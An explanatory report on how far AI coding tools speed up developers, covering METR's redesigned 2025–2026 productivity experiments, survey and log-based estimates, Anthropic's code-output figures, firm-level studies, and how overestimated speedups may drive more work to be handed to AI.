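In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to measure how the effect of AI was changing as the tools improved. The results suggested a speedup, but METR warned when it published them in February 2026 that they were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and many who joined did not submit some of their tasks.

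### A larger trial at a third of the pay

The second experiment largely repeated the design of the first, but with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks across 143 code bases. Ten developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. Coding agents were more widely used by then, and METR had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

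| Group | Change in completion time | 95% interval | A 100-minute task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The evidence for a change since early 2025 is stronger. If the results in the first two rows are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the comparison is imperfect because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row, and the lower pay may have influenced who came back.

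The gap between −18% and −4% may be due to chance, which would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. If the gap is real, the new developers' small gain is odd, since AI is supposed to help more in small, new projects.

Some posts nevertheless took the −18% to mean that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR’s developer productivity research*. But Bowley's claim that developers won't work without AI is too strong, since 57 of them agreed to. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, though probably the ones that matter most for measuring what AI can do.

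METR describes the result more strongly in one place than in another. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". The original post more cautiously says, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The cautious description fits the intervals better.

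### Twenty missing tasks

When METR surveyed the participants, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The true saving is 18.5%:

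(70 × 5% + 30 × 50%) / 100 = 18.5%

Now the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up most. The study includes only 80 tasks, and the measured saving is 10.6%:

(70 × 5% + 10 × 50%) / 80 = 10.6%

The coin flips still properly randomize the 80 tasks, so the estimate is correct for the work that entered the study, but it is much too low for the developer's work as a whole.

Long tasks can make the error larger. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

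Withheld tasks hide a speedup only if developers are at least partly right about which tasks AI speeds up. If they are wrong about the 20 withheld tasks in the first example, and AI saves only 5% on those as well, the true saving over all 100 tasks is 9.5%, slightly below the measured 10.6%. The first trial showed how wrong developers' expectations can be on average, but it also suggested that they could tell roughly which tasks suited AI best, which is enough for the argument to hold.

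### What the remaining data show

METR made the data public, so others could check whether AI helped more on the kinds of tasks that developers were likely to withhold. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates a change of −6% for the whole sample. TFD then split the tasks by the forecasts developers had made before the coin flip. The change was −12% for tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, and −5% for all other tasks.

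The difference is in the direction METR would expect, but it is weak evidence. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because it gave larger differences, and focused on estimates without saying how uncertain they are. AI can't save an hour on a 40-minute task, so the cutoff also partly separates long tasks from short ones, which may differ in other ways.

TFD also estimated an effect for each developer. The method pulls the individual estimates toward the average, so that a few lucky tasks don't make someone look extraordinary. The largest estimated gain was 25%.

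TFD then calculated what the overall saving would be if half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, AI helped more on the missing tasks by the same margin as in the split above, and the missing developers resembled the one with the 25% gain. The result was about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favor a large speedup and says that the result isn't a best guess. The actual saving could still be higher, because a task that takes two hours instead of 20 has a saving of 90%, far more than TFD could extrapolate from the developers who stayed.

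### Developers who stayed away

The absence of developers who declined to take part probably distorts the result in the same direction as the withheld tasks, since those who expect the most from AI have the most to lose if a task is randomly assigned to be done without it. METR doesn't say how many declined. One developer from the original group was "torn" when invited back, wanting to help with new data but liking AI too much to give it up.

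The lower pay must have made this worse. Suppose a developer values an hour of free time at $100, and a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without it. If the coin flip rules out AI, the task takes 18 extra hours, worth $1,800 to the developer. At $150 an hour, METR would pay $2,700 for those hours, but at $50 it would pay only $900. The developer would submit the task at the old rate and hold it back at the new one, even if AI hadn't improved between the two studies.

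METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that lower pay also contributed. This is plausible, but METR lowered the pay while the tools were changing, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Lower pay may also have attracted different people, such as those with more free time or those less in demand, and it's hard to say how that would affect the measured speedup.

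### Unfinished tasks and several agents at once

In the first trial, developers left about as many tasks unfinished with AI as without it. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

This can make AI look slow. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take. A developer expects a set of tasks to take an hour each, but half take one hour and half take three. With AI, the developer finishes them all, in two hours on average. Without AI, the developer gives up on the long ones, and the rest take one hour each. AI then seems to double the time. METR adjusts for the forecasts, but that can't fix this because every task had the same forecast.

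Agents caused a different problem. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some told METR that they found it hard to say how much time a task had taken. Suppose a developer switches between two agents and in an hour finishes two tasks that would each have taken an hour by hand. If the developer logs the full hour for each task, AI seems to have saved nothing. If the developer splits the hour between them, AI has halved the time. Logging only the minutes spent typing instructions would make the saving look larger still, and would probably leave out the effort of switching. The measured saving can therefore be too small or too large, depending on how the developer logs time.

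A trial that hands out tasks one at a time may also discourage people from running several agents. In its study of Claude Code logs, METR suggested that its trial design may understate the effect of AI for this reason.

Some participants said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or the amount of testing and documentation. The measured time saving understates AI's benefit if developers used it to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, and overstates it if they accepted worse code. Other participants said that they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited agents. METR has since pointed out that the tasks in both of its trials probably fall between what developers would choose without AI and what they would choose with it, because developers listed the tasks before knowing whether they could use AI.

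If developers have lost practice at coding without AI, the measured speedup could be too large. Rush had raised this as a problem for longer studies. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this loss already affects almost all software engineers, but it offers no measurements. If the post is right, a trial can still correctly show what would happen if today's developers lost their tools for a week, but it would overstate how much faster they are than before they had AI.

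METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on AI's effect for these developers. That seems right on balance, because withheld tasks, refusals to work without AI and unfinished work all probably make the measured speedup too small. But lost practice and badly logged agent time could make it too large, and nobody has measured the size of any of these errors.

### What a refusal reveals

Developers turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to work without AI half the time. Their refusals don't by themselves show that AI makes them much faster.

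The refusals show that these developers value AI, and probably that they believe it saves them a lot of time. But a developer may refuse because doing the work by hand would take ten times as long, because it would be dull, or because they have forgotten how to do parts of it. Someone who mistakenly believes AI saves them a lot of time will refuse just as firmly as someone who is right about it. In an analysis of how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) notes that people divide their time according to the speedup they perceive, which may not be the real one. The developers in the first trial could reasonably have refused to give up AI even while it was slowing them down.

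In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence of AI's value. The answers varied enormously, and some people named more than their whole estimated salary, which METR had a language model guess from their employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their own work, so what they would pay for a tool may be a poor measure of its value to their employer.

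The question was also hypothetical. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes letting people choose between doing a task with a newer model and doing it with an older one for more money. Both methods would measure more accurately how much people want AI, but would not show whether they are right about their speed.

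### Other ways to run the experiment

METR listed six ways to continue, each with a drawback. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, to make developers more willing to follow the rules. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, as in the first trial, going back to $150 an hour would raise the cost of developers' time from $80,000 to $240,000. A short experiment also leaves less time for long projects, where agents may help most, and some developers might refuse at any price METR could afford.

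Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from withholding tasks they would hate to do by hand. But the researchers would have to choose the task, and the result could depend heavily on that choice, as it probably did in the 2022 web server experiment. Half of the participants would also have to work without AI, so people could still refuse to join.

METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks. But a developer who won't do half of their work without AI is even less likely to join a study that might make them do all of it without AI. The comparison would also be less precise, because it would be between developers with different skills instead of between tasks done by the same developer.

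The other three options do not involve this kind of trial. Records of ordinary work are plentiful, and METR mentions that Claude Code writes roughly 4% of the commits on GitHub. This figure shows how widely people use the tool, but not how long the same work would have taken them by hand. Questionnaires are cheap, but respondents may again misjudge the effect of AI, a problem METR hopes to reduce with better questions and with studies of how people spend their time. Automatic tests of what agents can do alone avoid human judgment, but they can overstate the agents' abilities. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research reports, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues.

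Researchers in other fields had run into some of the same problems before METR published its update. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects human performance, in areas such as biosecurity and education. They describe recruitment as a familiar problem for which standard remedies are still largely adequate, and control groups as a harder one. METR's experience suggests that this is too optimistic about recruitment, at least in programming, where the chance of ending up in the control condition makes people reluctant to join.

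Paskov and colleagues list the phased rollout as one remedy. An organization introduces a new tool in stages and compares the people who have it with those still waiting. Nobody has to give up AI they already use, but the comparison measures only how much the new tool adds to the old ones.

### A newer model against an older one

Both LessWrong posts recommend making the same trade on purpose, by comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* puts the cost at around $10,000 per new model, for about 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI. It also names two weaknesses. The tasks may exaggerate the improvement, because AI companies have good reason to train their next model on tasks that are easy to set and grade. The work itself also changes. Engineers used to build basic parts of web pages by hand, but once Claude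 3.5 Sonnet had largely automated this, their speed at it would have had little bearing on their jobs.

METR tried this approach in November 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. They took 45% less time, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

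Every participant had a capable model, which removes the main reason to refuse. But one task can't represent research or programming in general. The pilot also had no group working by hand, so the factor of 1.8 doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 doubles someone's speed on this task compared with working by hand, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 halves their speed, they are still 10% slower with Fable 5 than without AI. The second case is far-fetched for such a recent model, but the pilot can't exclude it.

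METR's *Notes* lists no other developer trial between February and mid-November 2026. METR has also looked for evidence inside an AI company, where it doesn't have to persuade anyone to work without AI. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can read the conclusions but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

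## Estimates of the speedup in 2026

AI now almost certainly makes most developers faster at coding, but nobody knows by how much. METR found in its second experiment that the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI tend to drop out of a trial, so most estimates for 2026 come from surveys, logs and counts of code. METR's figures range from 1.4× to 13×, in large part because they measure different things.

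### How far the tools have come

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two main models in the 2025 trial, managed tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its tasks.

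Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't apply to real training runs, but the models' results can fairly be compared with each other.

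People in METR's November pilot worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and even the best fell short of the group's standard for its own staff. A tool that falls short of that standard can still save a developer a great deal of time, because the developer can correct its work.

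### What technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said AI made them 3× as fast, which corresponds to a 67% reduction in completion time.

METR also asked respondents how much more valuable AI had made their work, from their own point of view or that of their team or managers. It put the question in three ways, asking for the number of months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, the number of copies of themselves, without AI, that their team would have to hire to replace them, or a fraction of the value. Someone whose work had doubled in value should answer two months, two copies and one half.

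The medians for the three versions of the question ranged from 1.4× to 2×. METR designed the fraction question to match the question about months and was surprised that the answers differed noticeably. Wording can therefore change the estimate about as much as a new generation of tools might.

The sample is also far from random. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. It paid most respondents, $200 on average. METR's automatic checks flagged at least one answer as odd for about two thirds of respondents, but it excluded only ten people for having many such answers. METR warns that the 3× median for speed can change depending on how strict this filter is.

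### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR had expected respondents to give higher estimates for speed than for value because of task substitution, the shift toward tasks that AI has made quicker to do.

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output, and its size depends on which tasks one counts. METR defines uplift on old tasks as the factor by which AI speeds up the work people would do if they didn't have it. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their work becomes. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always fall in the same order:

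uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

If a developer spends half of a 40-hour week coding and half on meetings, documents and other work, and AI doubles only their coding speed, the coding takes 10 hours instead of 20. The same tasks then take 30 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 40/30, or 1.33×.

Now that coding is faster, the developer spends 30 hours coding and 10 hours on other work. Without AI, that coding would have taken 60 hours, so the whole week's work would have taken 70. The uplift on new tasks is 70/40, or 1.75×. This developer could give either answer in a survey, depending on which week they had in mind.

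The uplift in value has to lie between these figures. With AI, the developer could have done a third more of everything they used to do, which would have been worth 1.33 times as much. They chose a different mix, so the new mix must be worth at least that. Before AI, the developer could have done 40/70, or 57%, of the new week's work in 40 hours. They preferred the old mix, so the old week must have been worth at least 57% of the new one, and the new week is worth at most 70/40 = 1.75 times as much as the old.

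Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the same result for any number of tasks:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Here t₀ and t₁ are the hours each task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ are the number of times the person does each task before and after getting AI. Economists use the same inequality for the cost of living, where the measured rise in prices depends on whether they price the old shopping basket or the new one.

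The proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people divide their time in the best way, which requires them to know how much AI speeds up each task. The 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt that they know this.

If developers are wrong about where AI helps, the order can reverse, with a lower uplift on new tasks than on old ones. Suppose a developer without AI spends 20 hours a week fixing bugs and 20 building features. AI halves the time to fix bugs but makes features take 25% longer, and the developer believes the opposite. With AI, the old tasks would take 10 + 25 = 35 hours, an uplift of 40/35, or 1.14×. The developer therefore switches to spending 5 hours on bugs and 35 on features, based on the mistaken belief. That work would have taken 10 + 28 = 38 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 38/40, or 0.95×, which is a slowdown.

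#### Cadillac tasks

The gap between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks widens as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. In one of METR's examples, AI makes an engineer five times as fast at pull requests and no faster at documents. The uplift is 1.67× on old tasks, 2.24× in value and 3× on new tasks. The survey's medians show a similar pattern, which makes sense if people report their speed based on the work they do now.

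METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick. An example would be building a dashboard that takes 40 hours by hand and one hour with AI, and is worth about as much as two hours of ordinary work. AI makes this task 40 times faster, but the hour spent on it is only twice as valuable as an ordinary hour.

The economists Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him, even though cutting months of work to minutes can feel like an enormous gain. They think this may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

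This differs from the mistake in METR's first trial, where developers misjudged how long tasks took. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour may be right about the 39 hours saved and wrong only in counting them as a productivity gain.

### Estimates from session logs and merged code

METR studied 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its own staff ran in January 2026, and its estimates had the widest range of any study, from a speed factor of about 1.5× for one person to about 13× for another. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made the staff.

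A language model used a shortened version of each session to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. It did not count failed attempts or time spent setting up agents. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, but most were too long, which makes the speed factor too large.

METR measured the time spent with AI by adding up every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types an instruction at 10:05, studies the result and types again at 10:30 has used 25 minutes, but METR counts only 20. The total can therefore leave out time spent reading carefully, which again makes AI look faster. It can also make AI look slower, because someone who types one message and leaves is counted as working for the full ten minutes.

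Cadillac tasks, which developers would not have done without AI, inflate the figures further. METR checked eight of one staff member's pull requests and found that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that work was worthless, a speed factor of 4× would shrink to about 2.1×. In an Anthropic survey cited by METR, staff said they would not have done 27% of their work with Claude without it.

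The person with the 13× estimate averaged at least 2.3 agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may make the largest gains possible, but it may also produce a lot of work that nobody needed.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then took the median estimate for each pull request and added up the hours for each contributor and day.

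| Quarter | Days with merged work | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer could do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so if the estimates are right, the last column counts days of work that would have been impossible without AI. The 2.0% at the start comes from only two days, and nearly all of the growth happened in 2026. In the latest quarter, the estimate was still below 12 hours on three out of four days.

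These figures are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also divides a pull request's hours among the days on which its author saved changes, so if someone thinks about a problem for three days and writes the solution on the fourth, all the hours count toward the fourth. Epoch AI treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

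### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

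Its staff reported a smaller gain. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4× as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it was close to a question about uplift on old tasks and should exclude most Cadillac tasks.

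That 4× is still twice the highest median for value in METR's survey. Anthropic's staff had early access to a stronger model and may be unusually good at using it, or they may overestimate more. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also presents the poll and the code count as supporting each other. They point in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because watching an agent produce thousands of lines may make a person feel productive.

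#### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research goes when code output rises eightfold. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and used a standard economic formula in which research requires both code and other work:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83, because the formula gives code and other work equal exponents of 1/2.

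The formula also assumes that code can replace other work to a certain degree, so Kwa tried other degrees. The result barely changed.

| How well code can replace other work | Coding speed needed for 8× the code | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (the formula above) | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time on it, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding and need a smaller gain in speed. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly because of a mathematical coincidence at around eight times the code. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the result fell to between 2.33× and 2.66×. His central estimate is about 2.5×,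 and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2×.

These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. Kwa looked at ten developers from the 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI, and found that they wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which he calls a sketchy estimate, the real increase in code is 4.4× and research output rises by only 1.84× to 2.08×. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because output kept rising in 2026 after AI was already writing most of the code.

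Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR who worked on the 2025 trial, agrees that 2× is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5×. Kwa's first formula would then give a rise in research output of about 1.6×.

Rush's objection is strong because nobody outside Anthropic can check either assumption. Kwa's model also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly between coding and other work, and he concedes that they may write more code because it has become fun. He defends the size of the gain by citing METR's survey and the developers who refused to work without AI, but both show only what people believe about their speed.

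#### The pace of AI progress

If a company's researchers work twice as fast, its models improve less than twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. On that estimate, a 2.83× speedup for researchers makes progress 1.77× as fast.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

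For its October assessment, METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the growth ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

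Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This figure describes how quickly the models improve, not how quickly developers code.

A rough calculation connects the two. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. Inverting Greenblatt's formula then implies that researchers work about 2.7× as fast, which is close to Kwa's 2.5×. But the ends of METR's interval give 1.8× and 5×, so the agreement could easily be luck.

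### More code without much more finished software

Measured effects are much smaller at ordinary companies than at Anthropic. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare changes in output at firms that had adopted AI tools and firms that had not yet. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because early adopters may differ from other firms, but it covers far more people.

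After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older assistants had raised these by 12%, 9% and 5%, and of these increases only the one in commits was statistically significant. The effect on individual users is probably larger, since the researchers counted everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who rarely used them.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the issues that firms had resolved and put into use, and the whole projects they had completed. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but chance could explain the increases, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. A real gain could have been hidden if the issues had become larger, so the researchers had a model predict how long each would take an engineer. The average predicted time had not changed.

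They attribute the difference to code review. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. If a team wrote 100 pull requests a month and could review at most 110, and agents raised the number written to 123, the team would merge 110 and the backlog would grow by 13 every month. Its developers could be right that they write code 23% faster but wrong that the team delivers 23% more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which developers write much more code with AI but don't release as much new software.

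Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck there too as the amount of code grew. It now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs before it is merged. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data may find similar solutions, and the data end in March 2026, before the strongest agents came out. The lack of a clear gain in finished software may therefore be temporary.

### Whether developers still overestimate their speedup

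Nobody has measured the perception gap with the tools of 2026, so METR's 2025 trial is still the only guide to its size.

Even if the error were the same today, there would be more than one way to correct for it. Adding the trial's gap of 39 percentage points to the survey's median change in time of −67% gives −28%, or a speedup of 1.4×. Alternatively, the trial's developers believed in a speed factor about 1.5 times the real one (1.25× against 0.84×), and dividing the survey's 3× by 1.5 gives 2×. The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction, and the error may have changed since.

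There are some signs that people still overestimate their gains from AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. They know about the 2025 result, and METR leans weakly toward the view that this made their answers more accurate. They may instead have corrected too far, or do work that AI helps with less. When several of them estimated their speed factor for a day's work with Claude Code, every answer was also lower than the language model's estimate.

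METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The claims of two others didn't fit its understanding of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed more output but not necessarily more value. It had too little information about the other two. Extreme answers are the most likely to be mistaken, so this check is weak evidence about the typical respondent.

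The survey also asked about March 2025, around the time of METR's first trial, and the median respondent said that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3× at that point. The developers in that trial believed AI had given them a similar gain, but it had slowed them down. The survey covered many other kinds of work and asked about value instead of speed, so its respondents may have been right. Still, a year of experience and a well-publicized slowdown don't seem to have made people more modest in their estimates of how much the tools of early 2025 helped.

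People may also fail to notice AI's effects on their work other than speed. *Evolving with AI* compared the editor logs of 400 regular users of an AI assistant with those of 400 non-users from October 2022 to September 2024, and separately surveyed 62 developers who used AI.

| | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | What the 62 developers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 43.5% edited more, 50% saw no change |
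| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 25.8% switched tasks more, 21% less, 53.2% saw no change |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37.1% reused more outside code, 19.4% less, 43.5% saw no change |

The AI users deleted much more over time and switched windows more often, but about half of the people surveyed had noticed no change in either habit. The AI users seem to have not only typed more but also discarded a larger share of what they wrote. For every 100 additional characters they typed, they made about 17 additional deletions, compared with 10 for non-users.

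This is only suggestive, because the survey and the logs cover different people. The non-users did not use one assistant, but they may have used ChatGPT in a browser. All the logs also predate modern agents. A developer who directs several agents types and deletes little, so the same measurements would be much less informative today.

For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more realistic view than developers. It also hopes to survey the same respondents again. The median respondent expected AI to raise the value of their work by 2.5× in March 2027, and METR could compare that forecast with what respondents report then. A match would show that respondents are consistent, but both estimates could still be wrong.

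## How misjudged speedups lead to more work being handed to AI

A developer who overestimates how much time AI saves will probably use it for too many tasks. A manager who believes the same estimate may hire too few people, and an AI company may misread how close its models are to doing research without human help. These mistakes all affect handover, the transfer of work or decisions from people to AI systems.

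The evidence is much better for some steps of this argument than for others.

| Step | What people have observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overestimate the time AI saves | One trial found this with the tools of early 2025 | They still do, by a similar amount |
| People rely more on AI when they think better of it | Experiments show this for beliefs about accuracy | Beliefs about speed have the same effect |
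| Using AI leads people to use it more | This happened within one session of very short tasks | The effect lasts for months |
| Employers limit staff because of believed gains | Executives have publicly given this reason | Correct figures would have changed their decisions |
| AI companies use staff estimates to judge risk | Published risk assessments describe the surveys | Wrong estimates have changed a decision |
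| Errors become harder to correct | Fewer developers work without AI | Their beliefs become less accurate as a result |

Nobody seems to have followed the same people through all of these steps.

### One developer and ten tasks

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, the first takes 60 minutes, the second 70, and so on up to 150 for the last. The ratio of time with AI to time without it therefore runs from 0.6 to 1.5. The developer uses AI whenever they expect it to be faster.

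A developer who judges every task correctly uses AI for four of them. A second developer underestimates the ratio of time with AI to time without it by 0.39 on every task, the size of the perception gap in METR's 2025 trial. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 130 with it, the second developer expects AI to bring the time down to 91 minutes, and so uses it. In total, the second developer uses AI for eight tasks.

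| | Tasks given to AI | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 0 | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Judges correctly | 4 | 900 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Underestimates every ratio by 0.39 | 8 | 648 minutes | 960 minutes |

The overoptimistic developer takes an hour longer than one who judges the speedup correctly, but still saves 40 minutes compared with working by hand. They might never notice a problem, because AI is helping them overall, even though they believe it has saved them almost six hours.

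The loss is larger if the error is proportional. In the 2025 trial, developers believed their work took about two thirds of the measured time. A developer who misjudges every task in that proportion gives nine tasks to AI and needs exactly 1,000 minutes, so the time lost on the bad choices cancels the time saved on the good ones.

If better tools lower every ratio by 0.5, the tasks take between 10 and 100 minutes with AI. The correct judge gives nine tasks to AI and does the tenth by hand, since AI wouldn't make it any faster. The overoptimistic developer gives AI all ten. (Nobody can underestimate a 10-minute task by 39 minutes, but they would give that task to AI anyway.) Both need 550 minutes, so the error adds no time. It accounts for one of the ten tasks handed over, compared with four of eight with the old tools.

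### What makes people rely on a machine

The example assumes that people act on what they believe about AI. Psychologists have studied a similar question about automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". In their terms, the overoptimistic developer misuses AI on the tasks that take longer with it.

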